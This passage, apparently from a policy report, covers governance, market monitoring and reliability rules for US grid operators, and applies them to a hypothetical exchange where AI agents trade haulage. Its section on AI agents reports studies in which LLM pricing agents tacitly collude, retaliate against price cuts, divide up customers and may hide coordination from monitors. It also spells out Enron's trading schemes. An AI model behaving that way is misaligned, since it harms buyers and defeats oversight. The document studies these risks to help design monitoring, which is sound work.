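|---|---|---|
| Filing rights | Members must approve section 205 filings on the energy market and regional planning | The board can file alone |
| Members' votes | Binding on those subjects | Advisory, with two new fast procedures |
| Committees | Proposals go through several levels | Abolish one of the two senior committees |
| Directors' terms | Three years, renewable | Nine years, not renewable |
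| Openness | The board publishes its votes on the main rulebooks | Explore public sessions for major independent decisions |
| States' proposals | PJM has no duty to file them | PJM files some of them, under conditions |
| States' part in discussions | Regulators take part but cannot vote | Governors' representatives join them, and their joint proposals get equal treatment |
| Nominating directors | States have no vote | State appointees join the committee |

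The longer terms would affect the members' power as much as the change in voting. The members had refused to re-elect two directors in 2025, and a director who cannot stand again has less reason to worry about displeasing them.

PJM offered the states much less independence than they wanted. Before the conference, the Organization of PJM States, whose members are the states' utility regulators, explained that it wanted a way to bring proposals to FERC on equal terms with PJM and the transmission owners (OPSI, 2026). Under PJM's plan, the states could use the new procedure only for resource adequacy, which means having enough power plants to meet demand. A proposal would need support from a supermajority of the state regulators and a majority of PJM's members, and the board could still refuse to file it if it threatened reliability.

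On 30 September the Members Committee voted on three plans, one each from PJM, the consumer advocates and a group of members. Altenburg reported that only the members' plan passed. According to Power Play NJ (2026), a campaign newsletter that opposed the members' plan, the plan gives the states more say in discussions but lets the companies block proposals that states want to take to FERC (*Corporate PJM members shoot down consumer advocate proposal to reform grid operator*).

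State officials told PJM's board that the plan would even expand the members' power. It would give them control of a new steering committee and new filing rights over resource adequacy, on which the board can now file alone. Danielle Friel Otten, a Pennsylvania legislator, pointed out that FERC had asked for a more independent PJM and the members had responded by voting themselves a veto. The vote also took place under the disputed rules, so PJM could not agree to reduce the members' power without their consent.

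FERC had not ruled on the plan by early November, more than a month after its deadline. Its list of actions in the case still ended with the August notice. Consumers for Better Grid's *Federal Energy Regulators Must Stand by Promises to Reform PJM* (2026) urged FERC to reject the plan and require a formal role for the states.

### The case for a binding vote

Members know things the board does not. A company that runs power plants can see how a new rule would affect maintenance or fuel contracts, and competitors have a reason to find mistakes in each other's proposals. PJM agrees that this input improves its filings. But members can provide it through an advisory vote, so it does not justify a veto.

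Protecting investment is a better reason to give participants a veto. A power plant can take decades to earn back its cost, and its owner may have built it because of rules that a later board wants to change. A veto gives the owner some assurance that those rules will stay in place. But it can also protect an old plant from competition by a battery company that is ready to invest under better rules. FERC's requirement that rates be just and reasonable already gives some protection to both existing owners and newcomers.

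A veto can also restrain the operator. Simeone warned that a grid operator may develop interests of its own, even when its directors have no stake in the market. Customers as well as suppliers have used the veto. The distributors and consumer advocates who rejected the 2019 compromise might not have trusted PJM's board to protect them from higher prices.

Some members want to fix the process without giving up their power. Old Dominion Electric Cooperative (ODEC, 2026), for example, proposed ending subsidiaries' votes in the lower committees and holding more public board meetings. It would let states hold advisory votes but not give them formal votes or filing rights. Ending subsidiaries' votes would remove one advantage of large companies, but any two sectors could still block a proposal in the Members Committee.

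### Who can take a filing right away?

FERC's threat to impose reforms depends on how far it can change filing rights without the holders' consent. The main precedent is *Atlantic City Electric Co. v. FERC* (2002), in which several of PJM's utilities challenged conditions FERC had placed on their membership. FERC had required them to let PJM make all proposals on the design of transmission rates, and to get FERC's approval before taking their lines out of PJM.

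The federal appeals court in Washington rejected both conditions. It held that FERC could not take away the right Congress had given utilities to propose their own rates, although a utility could give up that right voluntarily. The court also held that FERC's power over sales and other transfers of utility property did not allow the agency to stop a utility from leaving an operator it had joined by choice.

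Transmission owners still control proposals on their own revenue and on the design of transmission rates. They also have certain rights to withdraw from PJM, and Blumsack notes that the threat of withdrawal can make important but controversial rules hard to pass. Making the members' votes advisory would not remove this influence.

States are in a weaker legal position because section 205 gives filing rights to utilities. Joseph Kelliher argued in *States cannot be granted filing rights under Section 205* (2026) that the states' proposal would force utilities to file changes they oppose and consider unjust. He is a former FERC chairman who later worked for NextEra Energy, a large owner of power plants, so he knows the law well but has also represented one side of the market.

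Operators can get around this problem by sharing their filing rights voluntarily. Blumsack cites MISO and SPP as possible models for sharing them with states. In a speech reproduced in Bacon's Rebellion's *PJM Technical Conference* (2025), Mark Christie, another former FERC chairman, called for states in PJM to have filing rights over how to divide the cost of new lines, as states in MISO do. PJM's board could also choose to share its rights over resource adequacy, according to R Street's *Testimony on FERC Technical Conference Regarding PJM Governance and Stakeholder Reforms*.

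One way to share the right to propose rules is a "jump ball", in which FERC receives proposals from both PJM and the states if they disagree on a major issue (Latitude Media, *PJM states don't think it's too big to fix*). The governors' version would let the states submit their proposal without first winning the support of PJM's members.

Peskoe (2026), in *FERC has options for modernizing PJM’s governance*, argued that FERC can change who holds filing rights at PJM and alter the committee that nominates directors, because it has jurisdiction over the governance of transmission. This does not necessarily conflict with Kelliher's argument, because FERC might be able to remove the members' veto without being able to give the states a filing right.

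*Atlantic City* may also be less of an obstacle to removing the veto than it seems. PJM is itself a utility under the Federal Power Act, so if FERC let PJM file changes to the Operating Agreement without the members' consent, FERC would be freeing a utility to use its filing right rather than taking one away. The 2004 ruling on CAISO's board could be a bigger obstacle, because the court refused to let FERC use section 206 to replace directors. FERC would have to show that the right to propose a market's rules affects rates more directly than the choice of directors does. That seems plausible, but the members would have a strong reason to challenge it in court.

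FERC has already turned down one attempt to reduce the members' power. In 2024 PJM and its transmission owners tried to move the planning rules out of the Operating Agreement so that the board could change them on its own. The members refused, and PJM took the plan to FERC, which rejected it because it would undermine PJM's independence (Goldberg 2026, *FERC Says Rejection Of PJM Grid-Planning Change Was Sound*). The appeals court upheld this decision in June 2026, and *DC Circ. Backs FERC Rejection Of Grid-Planning Deal* (Dreid 2026) reported that the problem was a single amendment. R Street likewise blames unnecessary changes that came with the transfer. FERC might therefore accept a version that only moved the planning rules.

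### A vote on the haulage exchange

Suppose the haulage exchange copied PJM's system, with four sectors made up of 5 model developers, 4 cloud companies, 200 hauliers and 300 shippers. A proposal would need a score of about 2.67, two-thirds of the maximum of 4. The board proposes letting hauliers who switch to another company's agent take everything the old agent has learned about their customers. All the hauliers and shippers vote in favour, but only one developer and one cloud company do, because the others want to make switching difficult. The sectors' shares in favour add up to 1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.25 = 2.45, so the proposal fails even though 502 of the 509 companies support it.

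The veto would be even easier to use than PJM's. With four sectors, a united sector could block a proposal with the support of just over a third of one other sector. Companies such as Google and Microsoft also develop models and rent out computing power, so they could have a subsidiary in each of the two smallest sectors. The exchange should count each corporate group only once, both in its lower committees and in the final vote.

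It could instead exclude the developers and cloud companies from voting, since they supply the participants rather than trade loads. But then only hauliers and shippers would vote, and either group could block the other, as they would over a price cap. SPP's two-sector formula might help.

Giving every agent a vote would be much worse than giving every company one, because A could create a thousand agents in an afternoon. But even with one vote per company, A could register forty small firms with one truck each. Giving each sector a fixed share of the vote would stop these firms from outvoting the shippers, but A might still control the hauliers' share. Allocating votes in proportion to loads carried would remove the reason to create such firms, but would openly give A the most influence.

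AI agents could also make it easier to take part. Haulier E cannot send someone to 400 meetings a year, but its agent could read every proposal and explain how each would affect a firm with ten trucks. Many companies that never vote at PJM might do so if voting took only ten minutes. But large companies could use agents to write many more proposals, and somebody at E would still have to decide how to vote. If most hauliers took advice from one developer's model, that developer could influence their votes on rules that affect its own business. The board would need to know which models the voters had consulted, or at least supply a neutral summary.

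If the vote were advisory, the seven companies could explain their objections but could not stop the board from letting hauliers take their agents' knowledge with them. The board should publish the score for each sector and give its reasons when it goes against the result. When there are several proposals, it should also ask voters to rank them, to learn which compromise has the most support.

Advisory votes work on the grid partly because FERC can still reject what the board proposes. The haulage exchange has no such regulator, so an advisory vote alone would leave the board with too much power. The founders could adapt the jump ball. If two-thirds of the weighted vote supported an alternative to a board proposal, an outside arbitrator would choose between the two. The arbitrator could let an urgent security rule take effect temporarily while considering the case. This would let the participants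 challenge the board without letting a few of them keep an old rule in place indefinitely.

The participants should not have sole control over the voting rules either. From 2009 to 2011, PJM's members discussed redistributing filing rights but never agreed, and in 2026 they rejected PJM's proposal to do so. Simeone suggested that FERC require regular reviews of each operator's governance, for example every five years. The exchange could go further and have its voting rules expire after five years unless the arbitrator renewed them. The companies that benefited from the old rules would then have to justify keeping them.

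## Who should watch for manipulation and collusion?

Some hauliers will look for ways to profit from flaws in the exchange's rules, however those rules are made. Grid operators rely on their market monitors to catch such manipulation and to measure market power, a company's ability to raise prices profitably. California's market had monitors from its start in 1998. Within months they warned FERC that the market was not competitive, but they could not make anyone act, and prices soared in 2000.

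### What traders did in California

The energy company Enron gave its trading schemes names such as Death Star and Get Shorty. CAISO's *Analysis of Trading and Scheduling Strategies Described in Enron Memos* (2002) explains how the schemes worked and estimates how much they earned.

Death Star took advantage of payments for relieving congestion. When companies wanted to send more power across a line than it could carry, CAISO charged them for using it and paid anyone who scheduled power in the opposite direction, because the two flows would partly cancel out. Enron could collect this payment without supplying any electricity:

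1. It scheduled power to enter California at one point on the border and leave at another, against the congested flow.
2. It scheduled the same power to travel back to where it had started, over lines outside California that CAISO did not control.
3. CAISO paid Enron for relieving the congestion, although no plant had produced power for the trade and no customer had used any.

CAISO's staff saw only the part of the loop inside California. They later searched their records for matching imports and exports and found about $2.8 million in payments to Enron that might have come from such loops. They could not be certain because the electronic tags that should have shown where the power came from were often missing or incomplete. CAISO's *Addendum to October 4, 2002 Report* (2003) gives revised results.

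In Get Shorty, a trader sold reserves to CAISO a day ahead and bought them back more cheaply in a market held shortly before delivery. Some traders may have had no plant to supply the reserves. Haulier E could do the same by selling the exchange ten standby trucks it doesn't have at 20 each, then buying them back at 5 each an hour before loading. E would make 150, but if the price rose and E could not buy them back, the exchange would be short ten trucks. Companies made a net $59.6 million by selling reserves to CAISO and buying them back, including about $5 million for Enron. CAISO could not tell how much came from reserves that never existed and how much from ordinary trading on a price difference.

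CAISO stopped one scheme quickly. Enron had collected congestion payments for scheduling exports that it cancelled after the market closed, earning $54,000 on three days in June and July 2000. CAISO banned the practice on 21 July, the day after the last of these, and it did not happen again. The ban was precise, and every cancelled export appeared in CAISO's own records.

Enron made far more from its trading website, EnronOnline, where it was the buyer or seller in every trade. FERC's staff report *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003) estimates that the information Enron gained there helped it make more than $500 million from speculation in 2000 and 2001. The staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs reported in 2002 that, on one day during the crisis, Enron traded natural gas with one other company 174 times at rising prices. Other users saw only the prices on offer,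 so they could not tell that the same two companies were behind all of those trades.

### What the crisis cost

*Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak, 2002) found that wholesale electricity cost $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000, up from $2.04 billion a year earlier. It attributed 59% of the increase, or about $4 billion, to market power and the rest to higher production costs and the profits that efficient plants would have earned even in a competitive market.

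The schemes with memorable names were a small part of the problem. Knowledge Problem's *CA Electricity Prices Result Of Market Power, Not Gaming?* reports that CAISO thought most of the overcharging came from companies that charged high prices simply because they could.

Frank Wolak, a Stanford economist who chaired CAISO's outside Market Surveillance Committee, explained to the Senate how power plant owners could drive up prices without conspiring. A dry year had cut the supply of hydroelectric power from the Pacific Northwest, and California's imports in late summer fell to about half the previous year's level. Owners of gas-fired plants found that if they withheld some of their electricity, they could earn more on the rest, and each could work this out alone.

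California's utilities also bought too much of their power at the last minute. Wolak (2002) gave the example of a plant that produces 450 megawatt-hours. If its owner has already sold 400 of them at a fixed price, a $1 rise in the market price earns the owner only $50. Without that contract, the same rise earns $450, nine times as much. Long-term contracts and the utilities' own plants covered more than 90% of demand in the main eastern markets but only about 40% in California. Fixed-price advance sales could also reduce the incentive to push up prices on the haulage exchange. If A had sold 36 of its 40 trucks in advance, raising the price by 10 would earn it 40 instead of 400.

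Accounts still differ on how much of the shortage was real. FERC's staff considered a supply shortfall and poor market design the root causes, with manipulation making matters worse. Wolak called the scarcity artificial, pointing out that daily demand peaked at no more than 34,000 megawatts during the blackouts of early 2001, although CAISO had supplied more than 43,000 the summer before. CAISO blamed the blackouts on limited offers from suppliers and on transmission bottlenecks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cal-ISO Says Enron Didn’t Force Blackouts*.

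### Why the monitors could not stop it

In August 1998, two monitoring committees sent FERC reports of weak competition, and one of them called for price caps. In September 2000, *An Analysis of the June 2000 Price Spikes* (Wolak, Nordhaus and Shapiro, 2000) estimated that revenue from electricity sales had been 37% higher in May and 182% higher in June than it would have been in a competitive market. In February 2001, CAISO gave FERC a study of how 15 individual companies had bid.

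FERC was slow to use this evidence. Its staff had about three months for their first inquiry in 2000 and no power to demand documents. They reported on 1 November that proving abuse by any particular company would take further investigation. FERC did not order one until February 2002, after Enron had gone bankrupt. That October, the head of Enron's western trading desk pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud.

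Wolak told the Senate that California had plenty of monitors who could measure market power, but none who could change the rules or impose penalties to limit it.

CAISO's rulebook had contained rules against manipulation since 1998, and FERC's staff later concluded that these allowed CAISO to impose penalties. But the rules did not stop Enron, and some of them were vague, such as those against taking unfair advantage of the market's rules or behaving in ways inconsistent with a competitive market. Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues (2006), in *Inefficiencies and Market Power in Financial Arbitrage*, found that this kind of uncertainty discouraged useful trading. Prices for the same power often differed predictably between California's markets, and traders would have narrowed the gap by buying in the cheaper market and selling in the more expensive one. Most firms stayed away because they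 did not know whether FERC or CAISO would penalise them.

### New powers and a clearer job

Congress strengthened FERC's enforcement powers in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which banned manipulation of wholesale electricity markets and allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Under the rule FERC adopted in 2006, it must prove that a trader used fraud or deception and did so intentionally or recklessly. In 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay $410 million over bidding in California and the Midwest that CAISO's monitors had noticed.

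FERC defined the monitors' own job in Order 719, the 2008 order that also dealt with how boards listen to the public. Every grid operator's monitor must:

- assess the market's rules and recommend changes
- report regularly on how well the market is working
- refer suspected violations to FERC's enforcement staff, including violations by the operator

The operator has to give its monitor the data and staff the job requires. A monitor typically sees every bid and each plant's running costs, outages and output. It leaves punishment to FERC. An operator can charge a fixed penalty set in its tariff for an obvious breach, such as missing a deadline, but cases that depend on motive go to the regulator. This separation protects companies from a monitor that both investigates and judges them. It also means that a regulator can leave a monitor's warning unaddressed, as happened in California.

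Automatic price caps avoid some of this delay, because they lower the price before anyone decides who is to blame.

### Capping offers on the haulage exchange

A single cap on the whole market is the simplest kind, but California's had little effect on market power. Wolak and his fellow committee members estimated that lowering the cap from $750 to $250 would have reduced their measure of market power in May and June 2000 by only about 20%. Average prices were higher in August, under the $250 cap, than in June, under the $750 cap, although Californians used almost the same amount of electricity in both months.

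PJM instead caps the offers of particular sellers when too few companies can meet the demand. The rule builds on the idea of a "pivotal" supplier, one without which the market cannot meet demand. On the haulage exchange, shippers need 60 loads moved and the hauliers have 120 trucks. Without A's 40 trucks, 80 remain, so neither A nor any of the smaller hauliers is pivotal. If the shippers needed 90 loads moved, A would be pivotal and could set its own price.

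PJM's test is stricter because a few large sellers can keep prices high together even if none of them could do so alone. It removes the supplier being tested and the two largest others, then divides the remaining supply by demand. If the result is 1 or less, the supplier fails, and PJM can limit the supplier's offer to its costs. Testing C removes A, B and C, which leaves 30 trucks for 60 loads, so C fails with a ratio of 0.5.

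| Haulier | Trucks removed | Trucks left | Ratio at 60 loads | Ratio at 35 loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or C | A, B and C: 90 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| D | A, B and D: 90 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| E | A, B and E: 80 | 40 | 0.67 | 1.14 |

All five hauliers fail the test at 60 loads, and even at 35 loads only E passes. Suppose B, C, D and E each spend 85 to carry a load but ask 100. PJM generally lets a supplier add 10% to its costs, so an exchange using that rule would cap their offers at 93.50. If the exchange pays every haulier the same clearing price, the shippers would save 6.50 a load, or 390 an hour at 60 loads.

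This test can be applied without accusing anyone, and it works equally well on a person, a simple program or an AI agent. But on this exchange it would apply in almost every busy hour, so the exchange would in effect be regulating the hauliers' prices. It would have to know their costs, and if it used last year's wages, C might lose money on each load and withdraw its trucks. PJM has many more suppliers than this exchange and mainly uses the test where a full transmission line cuts off part of the grid from competitors.

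New York's grid operator can cap a power plant's offer if it is far above the plant's normal level and would substantially raise the market price. This rule leaves most sellers alone, but it may work badly for AI agents. An operator can estimate the normal level from a plant's recent accepted offers, so if several agents slowly raised their prices together, the normal level would rise too.

### Who employs the monitor?

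At a FERC conference in April 2007, PJM's market monitor, Joseph Bowring, publicly accused PJM's management of interfering with his work, including by trying to change and delay his unit's reports. Bowring and his staff were PJM employees, so the managers whose market they criticised also controlled their jobs. State regulators and several customers complained to FERC. Under the resulting settlement, a separate company, Monitoring Analytics, took over the monitoring in August 2008, with Bowring as its president.

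Two months later, Order 719 required monitors who carry out the main duties to report to the operator's board rather than to its managers. It did not require other operators to follow PJM's example, and grid operators still use several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Examples | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal: the operator's employees | SPP | They know the software and can question its engineers directly | Their careers depend on the organisation they criticise |
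| External: a separate company | PJM, MISO | Managers cannot rewrite its reports | It needs the operator's data and wants its contract renewed |
| Hybrid: both | New York, New England | Each can check the other's work | It costs more, and each may leave a problem to the other |

CAISO has both a committee of outside experts and an internal monitoring department that reports to its board. California's experience suggests that the choice between internal and outside monitors matters less than what happens after they report a problem. The outside committee was independent enough to criticise everyone, including FERC, but could not stop the overcharging.

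An external monitor makes the most sense for the haulage exchange, especially if A supplies the software. Small exchanges could share a monitor, as several grid operators share the firm Potomac Economics. A shared monitor could also see trades that cross from one exchange to another. CAISO's staff could not check the records for the missing half of the Death Star loop.

The monitor would probably use AI to read millions of offers and messages. It should not depend on a model from a company whose agents trade on the exchange, for the same reason that the developer's employees should not sit on the board.

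### Do AI agents collude without instructions?

An AI agent could copy any of Enron's schemes. Researchers have concentrated on a different danger, tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without agreeing to do so. By 2020, Calvano and colleagues had shown that simple pricing programs could learn to do this by trial and error. In work that first appeared in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same kind of result with language models. Nobody told their agents to collude, and small changes in the instructions changed prices a lot. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes how Fish and colleagues looked for a reason by examining the agents' written plans and rerunning the experiment from chosen points. The agents seemed to avoid price cuts partly because they expected retaliation.

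Those agents were nearly identical. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether high prices survive when the sellers differ. Its agents used DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, and repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. Each could see its own price, sales and profit but did not know how customers would respond to a price change. The researchers told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "myopic" agents to care only about the present.

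| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One language-model agent, one simpler learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

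Five similar agents barely raised prices, but that may not protect an exchange with five hauliers. A haulier competes only with others that serve the same route, and many routes might have just two or three. Using different models also did little to keep prices down. The larger and smaller versions settled into the roles of leader and follower, and prices stayed almost as high as between identical agents.

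Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, asked whether agents that charge high prices are colluding. A cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who cheats, and agents may charge high prices for other reasons, such as misunderstanding the market. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared its rival's response with what the rival did in the original. When both agents charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, the rival is enforcing the high price if it also drops to 1.63 and its response makes the cut unprofitable.

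Of nine agents that received only written instructions, just one, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, punished a rival's price cut. It matched a 10% cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different opponents and then paired it with a copy of itself. After training against an opponent that copied its last price, it kept prices high in all three runs but ignored a rival's cuts. After training against an opponent that often cheated, it learned to match cuts, and in four of nine runs the copies enforced a high price. The main pairs from both kinds of training charged the same prices and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so someone looking only at prices could not have told them apart.

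Keppo and colleagues think the distinction matters less, because customers pay the high price whatever caused it. They are right when the question is whether to cap an offer, but Tran and Yu's test matters if the exchange wants to know whether a newcomer could bring prices down. A haulier that undercut the first pair would win business, while the second pair would match its price until price cuts were no longer profitable.

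Ordinary commercial tuning can make the problem worse. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers repeatedly revised additional instructions for their agents. The agents' prices became steadier, their profits moved closer to monopoly levels, and the improved coordination carried over to new settings. The revised instructions included keeping a stable discount and avoiding ties. A haulier could adopt them without noticing that they also helped its competitors.

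Agents can also divide customers among themselves. Tran and Yu cite a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which language-model agents sold several products and each came to dominate particular ones. If B's agent stopped bidding on northern routes and C's on southern ones, each offer might look normal, but shippers on each route would have only one haulier.

These results come from simple simulated markets, and most of the models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. They show that agents can keep prices high without being told to, but not how often companies' agents do so in practice.

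### What the monitor would need to see

The haulage exchange would already have every offer and result. Other evidence would be harder to get.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | An open agreement on prices or routes | Agents may communicate elsewhere or hide a meaning in ordinary text |
| The model behind each agent | Competitors that rely on copies of one model | Hauliers and developers may treat it as a trade secret |
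| Instructions and tuning records | Rules that reward steady, matching prices | They also contain a haulier's commercial strategy |
| The agent's written reasoning | Plans to retaliate against a price cut | What an agent writes may not match what it does |
| A working copy of the agent | Its response to a forced price cut | It may hold confidential information about customers |

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* suggests that regulators may need to examine agents' instructions and reasoning as well as their prices. The reasoning can help them decide what to investigate, but it is weak proof. Tran and Yu found that GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and other pricing agents in up to 16%, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. Reid and colleagues list coordination that evades monitoring as a risk of multi-agent systems.

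A working copy of each haulier's agent would be the most valuable evidence, since the monitor could use it to run Tran and Yu's test. The exchange could require members to supply a copy and store the copies on computers that only the monitor controls. Hauliers could replace real customers' details with invented ones. If a developer refused to allow copying, the monitor could compare similar routes after one haulier cut its price, although the result would be less certain.

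*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) goes further, arguing that agents should need a certificate before they make market decisions. In that study, even a model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on one ordinary graphics card, learned to collude tacitly. Certification would catch some bad agents early, but Tran and Yu's trained agents behaved differently depending on their opponents, their training run and even a price mentioned in their instructions. An agent that passed when tested alone might collude with copies of itself, so the monitor would have to test combinations of agents and repeat the tests after major updates.

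Publishing every offer immediately would help E prove that the exchange had treated it unfairly, but it would also help the hauliers' agents watch and match one another. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, giving one agent less data on past prices cut the increase from 22% to 7%. Order 719 requires a compromise from grid operators, which generally publish bids after about three months without naming the bidders. The haulage exchange could do the same while giving the monitor everything immediately. E could then ask the monitor to investigate a suspicious ranking without waiting for publication.

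### When nobody intended it

The 2005 ban on manipulation is hard to apply to AI agents because FERC must prove that someone acted intentionally or recklessly. If B and C each tell an agent to maximise long-term profit and the agents settle on a high price, there may be no such person. Competition law may not help much either, since it mainly targets agreements between people.

But electricity law also has remedies that do not depend on intent. Wolak told the Senate that if FERC finds a price unjust and unreasonable, it can order refunds even when every company followed the rules. FERC's staff concluded that they could prove a breach of the tariff without proving the trader's intent. Wolak (2001), in *Will the FERC See the Light on the Law?*, pointed out that using market power to raise prices is legal under American antitrust law but illegal under the Federal Power Act.

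No equivalent of the Federal Power Act covers the exchange, so its members would have to accept similar terms by contract. They could agree, for example, that if prices on a route stay more than 10% above an independent estimate of the competitive level for a month, the exchange will cap offers there until competition improves. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, this rule would have applied with two, three or four patient agents, but not with five. Wolak wanted FERC to set its trigger publicly and in advance. If the exchange did the same, hauliers wouldn't have to guess what the monitor will allow.

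Some trading needs its own precise rule. FERC's staff found that the power company Reliant had repeatedly bought and sold many times the gas it needed in rapid bursts, then profited by selling near the top of the price rise it had caused. The staff estimated that this raised the price of gas at one Californian trading point by $8.54 per million British thermal units in December 2000, yet it broke no existing rule. They recommended an automatic alarm for large amounts of buying and selling in a short time, with the traders' identities sent straight to FERC. Such an alarm would be even more useful on an exchange where agents can trade thousands of times an hour.

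Penalties would still be appropriate in some cases. If the monitor shows B that its agent punishes competitors for cutting prices, and B keeps using the agent unchanged, B can no longer say that nobody knew. The exchange could treat B's continued use of the agent as recklessness and fine it, while a haulier that corrected its agent promptly would only have to refund the overcharge.

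## Who should set the reliability rules and be able to disconnect an agent?

A faulty AI agent can disrupt the haulage exchange even if nobody profits from it. Suppose C's agent starts accepting every load it sees and takes on 60, but C has only 20 trucks. Two thirds of the freight stays at the depot while other hauliers' trucks stand idle. The exchange needs rules that everyone follows to prevent this, and someone who can stop it within minutes if it happens. On American grids, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes reliability standards with the industry, and FERC approves them or sends them back. Grid operators give orders in real time, and in an emergency they can tell utilities to cut off customers.

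### From peer pressure to law

Utilities wrote their first voluntary operating guides in 1962. They founded NERC's predecessor in 1968, after a 1965 blackout across the Northeast. According to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), the early system relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. Each utility depended on its neighbours' reliability as well as its own.

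Competition strained this arrangement. A utility that paid for extra training or tree-trimming also protected its competitors, who might not do the same. In 1997 and 1998, a NERC panel and a government task force both recommended mandatory rules. NERC reorganised itself on the model of the bodies that police stockbrokers under government supervision, and helped draft a law to give it similar powers. Several bills in Congress included the text, but none passed.

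On 14 August 2003, a software fault disabled the alarms in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. Its staff did not realise that power lines were failing after touching overgrown trees, so they did not reduce the load on the remaining lines or warn their neighbours in time. The failure spread across the Northeast within minutes. More than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada lost power, at a cost of about $10 billion. Investigators found that companies' violations of NERC's voluntary standards had contributed directly to the blackout.

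Two years later Congress passed the law, using NERC's text almost word for word. It became section 215 of the Federal Power Act. FERC chose NERC as the national standards body and approved an initial 83 standards.

### What section 215 allows

The U.S. Code requires everyone who uses, owns or operates part of the high-voltage system to comply with the reliability standards. The law exempts only Alaska and Hawaii, so it applies in Texas even though FERC does not regulate the Texas market. It also requires the standards body to be independent of the companies it regulates but to give them fair representation in choosing its directors.

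FERC cannot rewrite a standard it dislikes. It must send the standard back to NERC, although it can order NERC to propose one on a specific matter. *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC* (2023) describes the conflict over how far FERC can dictate the content of such a proposal. By law, FERC must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, but it must not defer to NERC on how a standard would affect competition. That exception would matter on the haulage exchange too, because a safety test that only a large haulier could afford would also exclude its smaller competitors.

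NERC can penalise a company after giving it notice and a chance to be heard. The penalty takes effect no sooner than the 31st day after NERC sends FERC the record of the case. The company can ask FERC for a review, but this does not suspend the penalty unless FERC orders it. A penalty must reflect how serious the violation was and whether the company tried to fix it promptly. The maximum fine under the 2005 law was $1 million per violation per day. NERC can also restrict what a company does.

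Section 215 does not let NERC or FERC order anyone to build a power plant or power line. A similar limit would suit the exchange. Its reliability rules could require C's agent to check that a truck is free before accepting a load, but could not require C to buy more trucks.

### Should the regulated companies write the rules?

The companies that must obey NERC's standards also help draft them and vote on them. According to *The FERC's Reliability and Enforcement Programs* (2012), critics considered the drafting process the central problem, while NERC and the industry considered it indispensable.

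The critics' best evidence is how long it took to agree on cold-weather rules. FERC (2024) noted in an order that the industry had known since at least 2011 that power plants needed to prepare for winter. FERC told NERC in February 2023 to strengthen its standard, but the companies voted down a proposed update later that year, and NERC's chair warned that NERC might miss FERC's deadline, as Utility Dive reported. FERC approved a new version in June 2024 and gave NERC nine months to improve it further.

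The next draft won 44.54% of the vote, about two percentage points more than the previous draft but below the 67% it needed. In January 2025, with FERC's deadline in March, NERC's board used a special power to finish the standard without another industry vote, according to NERC (2025). The industry's engineers still worked on the draft, and the public had 45 days to comment. FERC approved the standard, which took effect that October.

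A plant owner may have a sound reason to vote against a winter standard. A requirement that costs little at a new gas plant may be impractical for an old wind turbine. A regulator that set the requirement alone might drive some plants out of business and leave less power for the next cold spell. That is a good reason to have the owners' engineers draft the standard, but it doesn't justify giving the owners a veto, because customers suffer much of the harm when plants freeze.

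NERC has since changed the process. In *Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Task Force*, Henry cites the trouble over winter rules as one reason. NERC's board accepted the reforms in February 2026, and in *NERC Standard Modernization Effort Moves to Implementation Phase*, Mitchell expected them to begin in May. Technical experts will first check that a proposed standard addresses a real and urgent risk. Companies will have more say while NERC drafts it, so that the final vote mainly confirms an existing consensus.

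A pool of around 24 members will cast that vote, instead of a large group that forms for each standard. Curry, in *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development*, reports that some utilities fear the faster process will reduce quality and the smaller pool will lack diverse expertise. A smaller pool may also be easier for a few companies to dominate. NERC's existing rules help guard against this by giving a company and its affiliates one shared vote in each segment of the industry, a limit NERC (2026) repeated in an announcement about data-centre standards. PJM's lower committees place no such limit on large companies.

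The Agentic AI Foundation is roughly where NERC was before 2005. Its members have the expertise to write standards, but it cannot make anyone follow them. The haulage exchange could make a standard binding through its membership contract. Members' engineers could draft the standard with advisers representing shippers and drivers. If the engineers missed a deadline, the exchange's board could adopt its own version. The outside arbitrator who settles disputes over other rules could send back a standard that unfairly excluded small hauliers.

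### Texas in February 2021

In February 2011, cold weather shut down power plants in Texas, and the grid operator, ERCOT, had to order rotating power cuts. Staff from FERC and NERC investigated and advised plant owners to insulate pipes, protect instruments and prepare for lower temperatures, but many owners did not follow the advice. Owners had to file emergency plans with the state, but neither federal nor state rules required them to protect their plants to any particular standard.

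A longer and colder storm arrived ten years later. Early on 15 February 2021, power plants were failing faster than utilities could reduce demand, and the grid's frequency fell from its normal 60 cycles per second to about 59.3. It stayed below 59.4 for 4 minutes and 23 seconds before the power cuts that ERCOT ordered raised it. If it had stayed that low for nine minutes, many of the remaining plants would have disconnected automatically to protect themselves, probably bringing down the whole Texan grid. Restarting it could have taken weeks.

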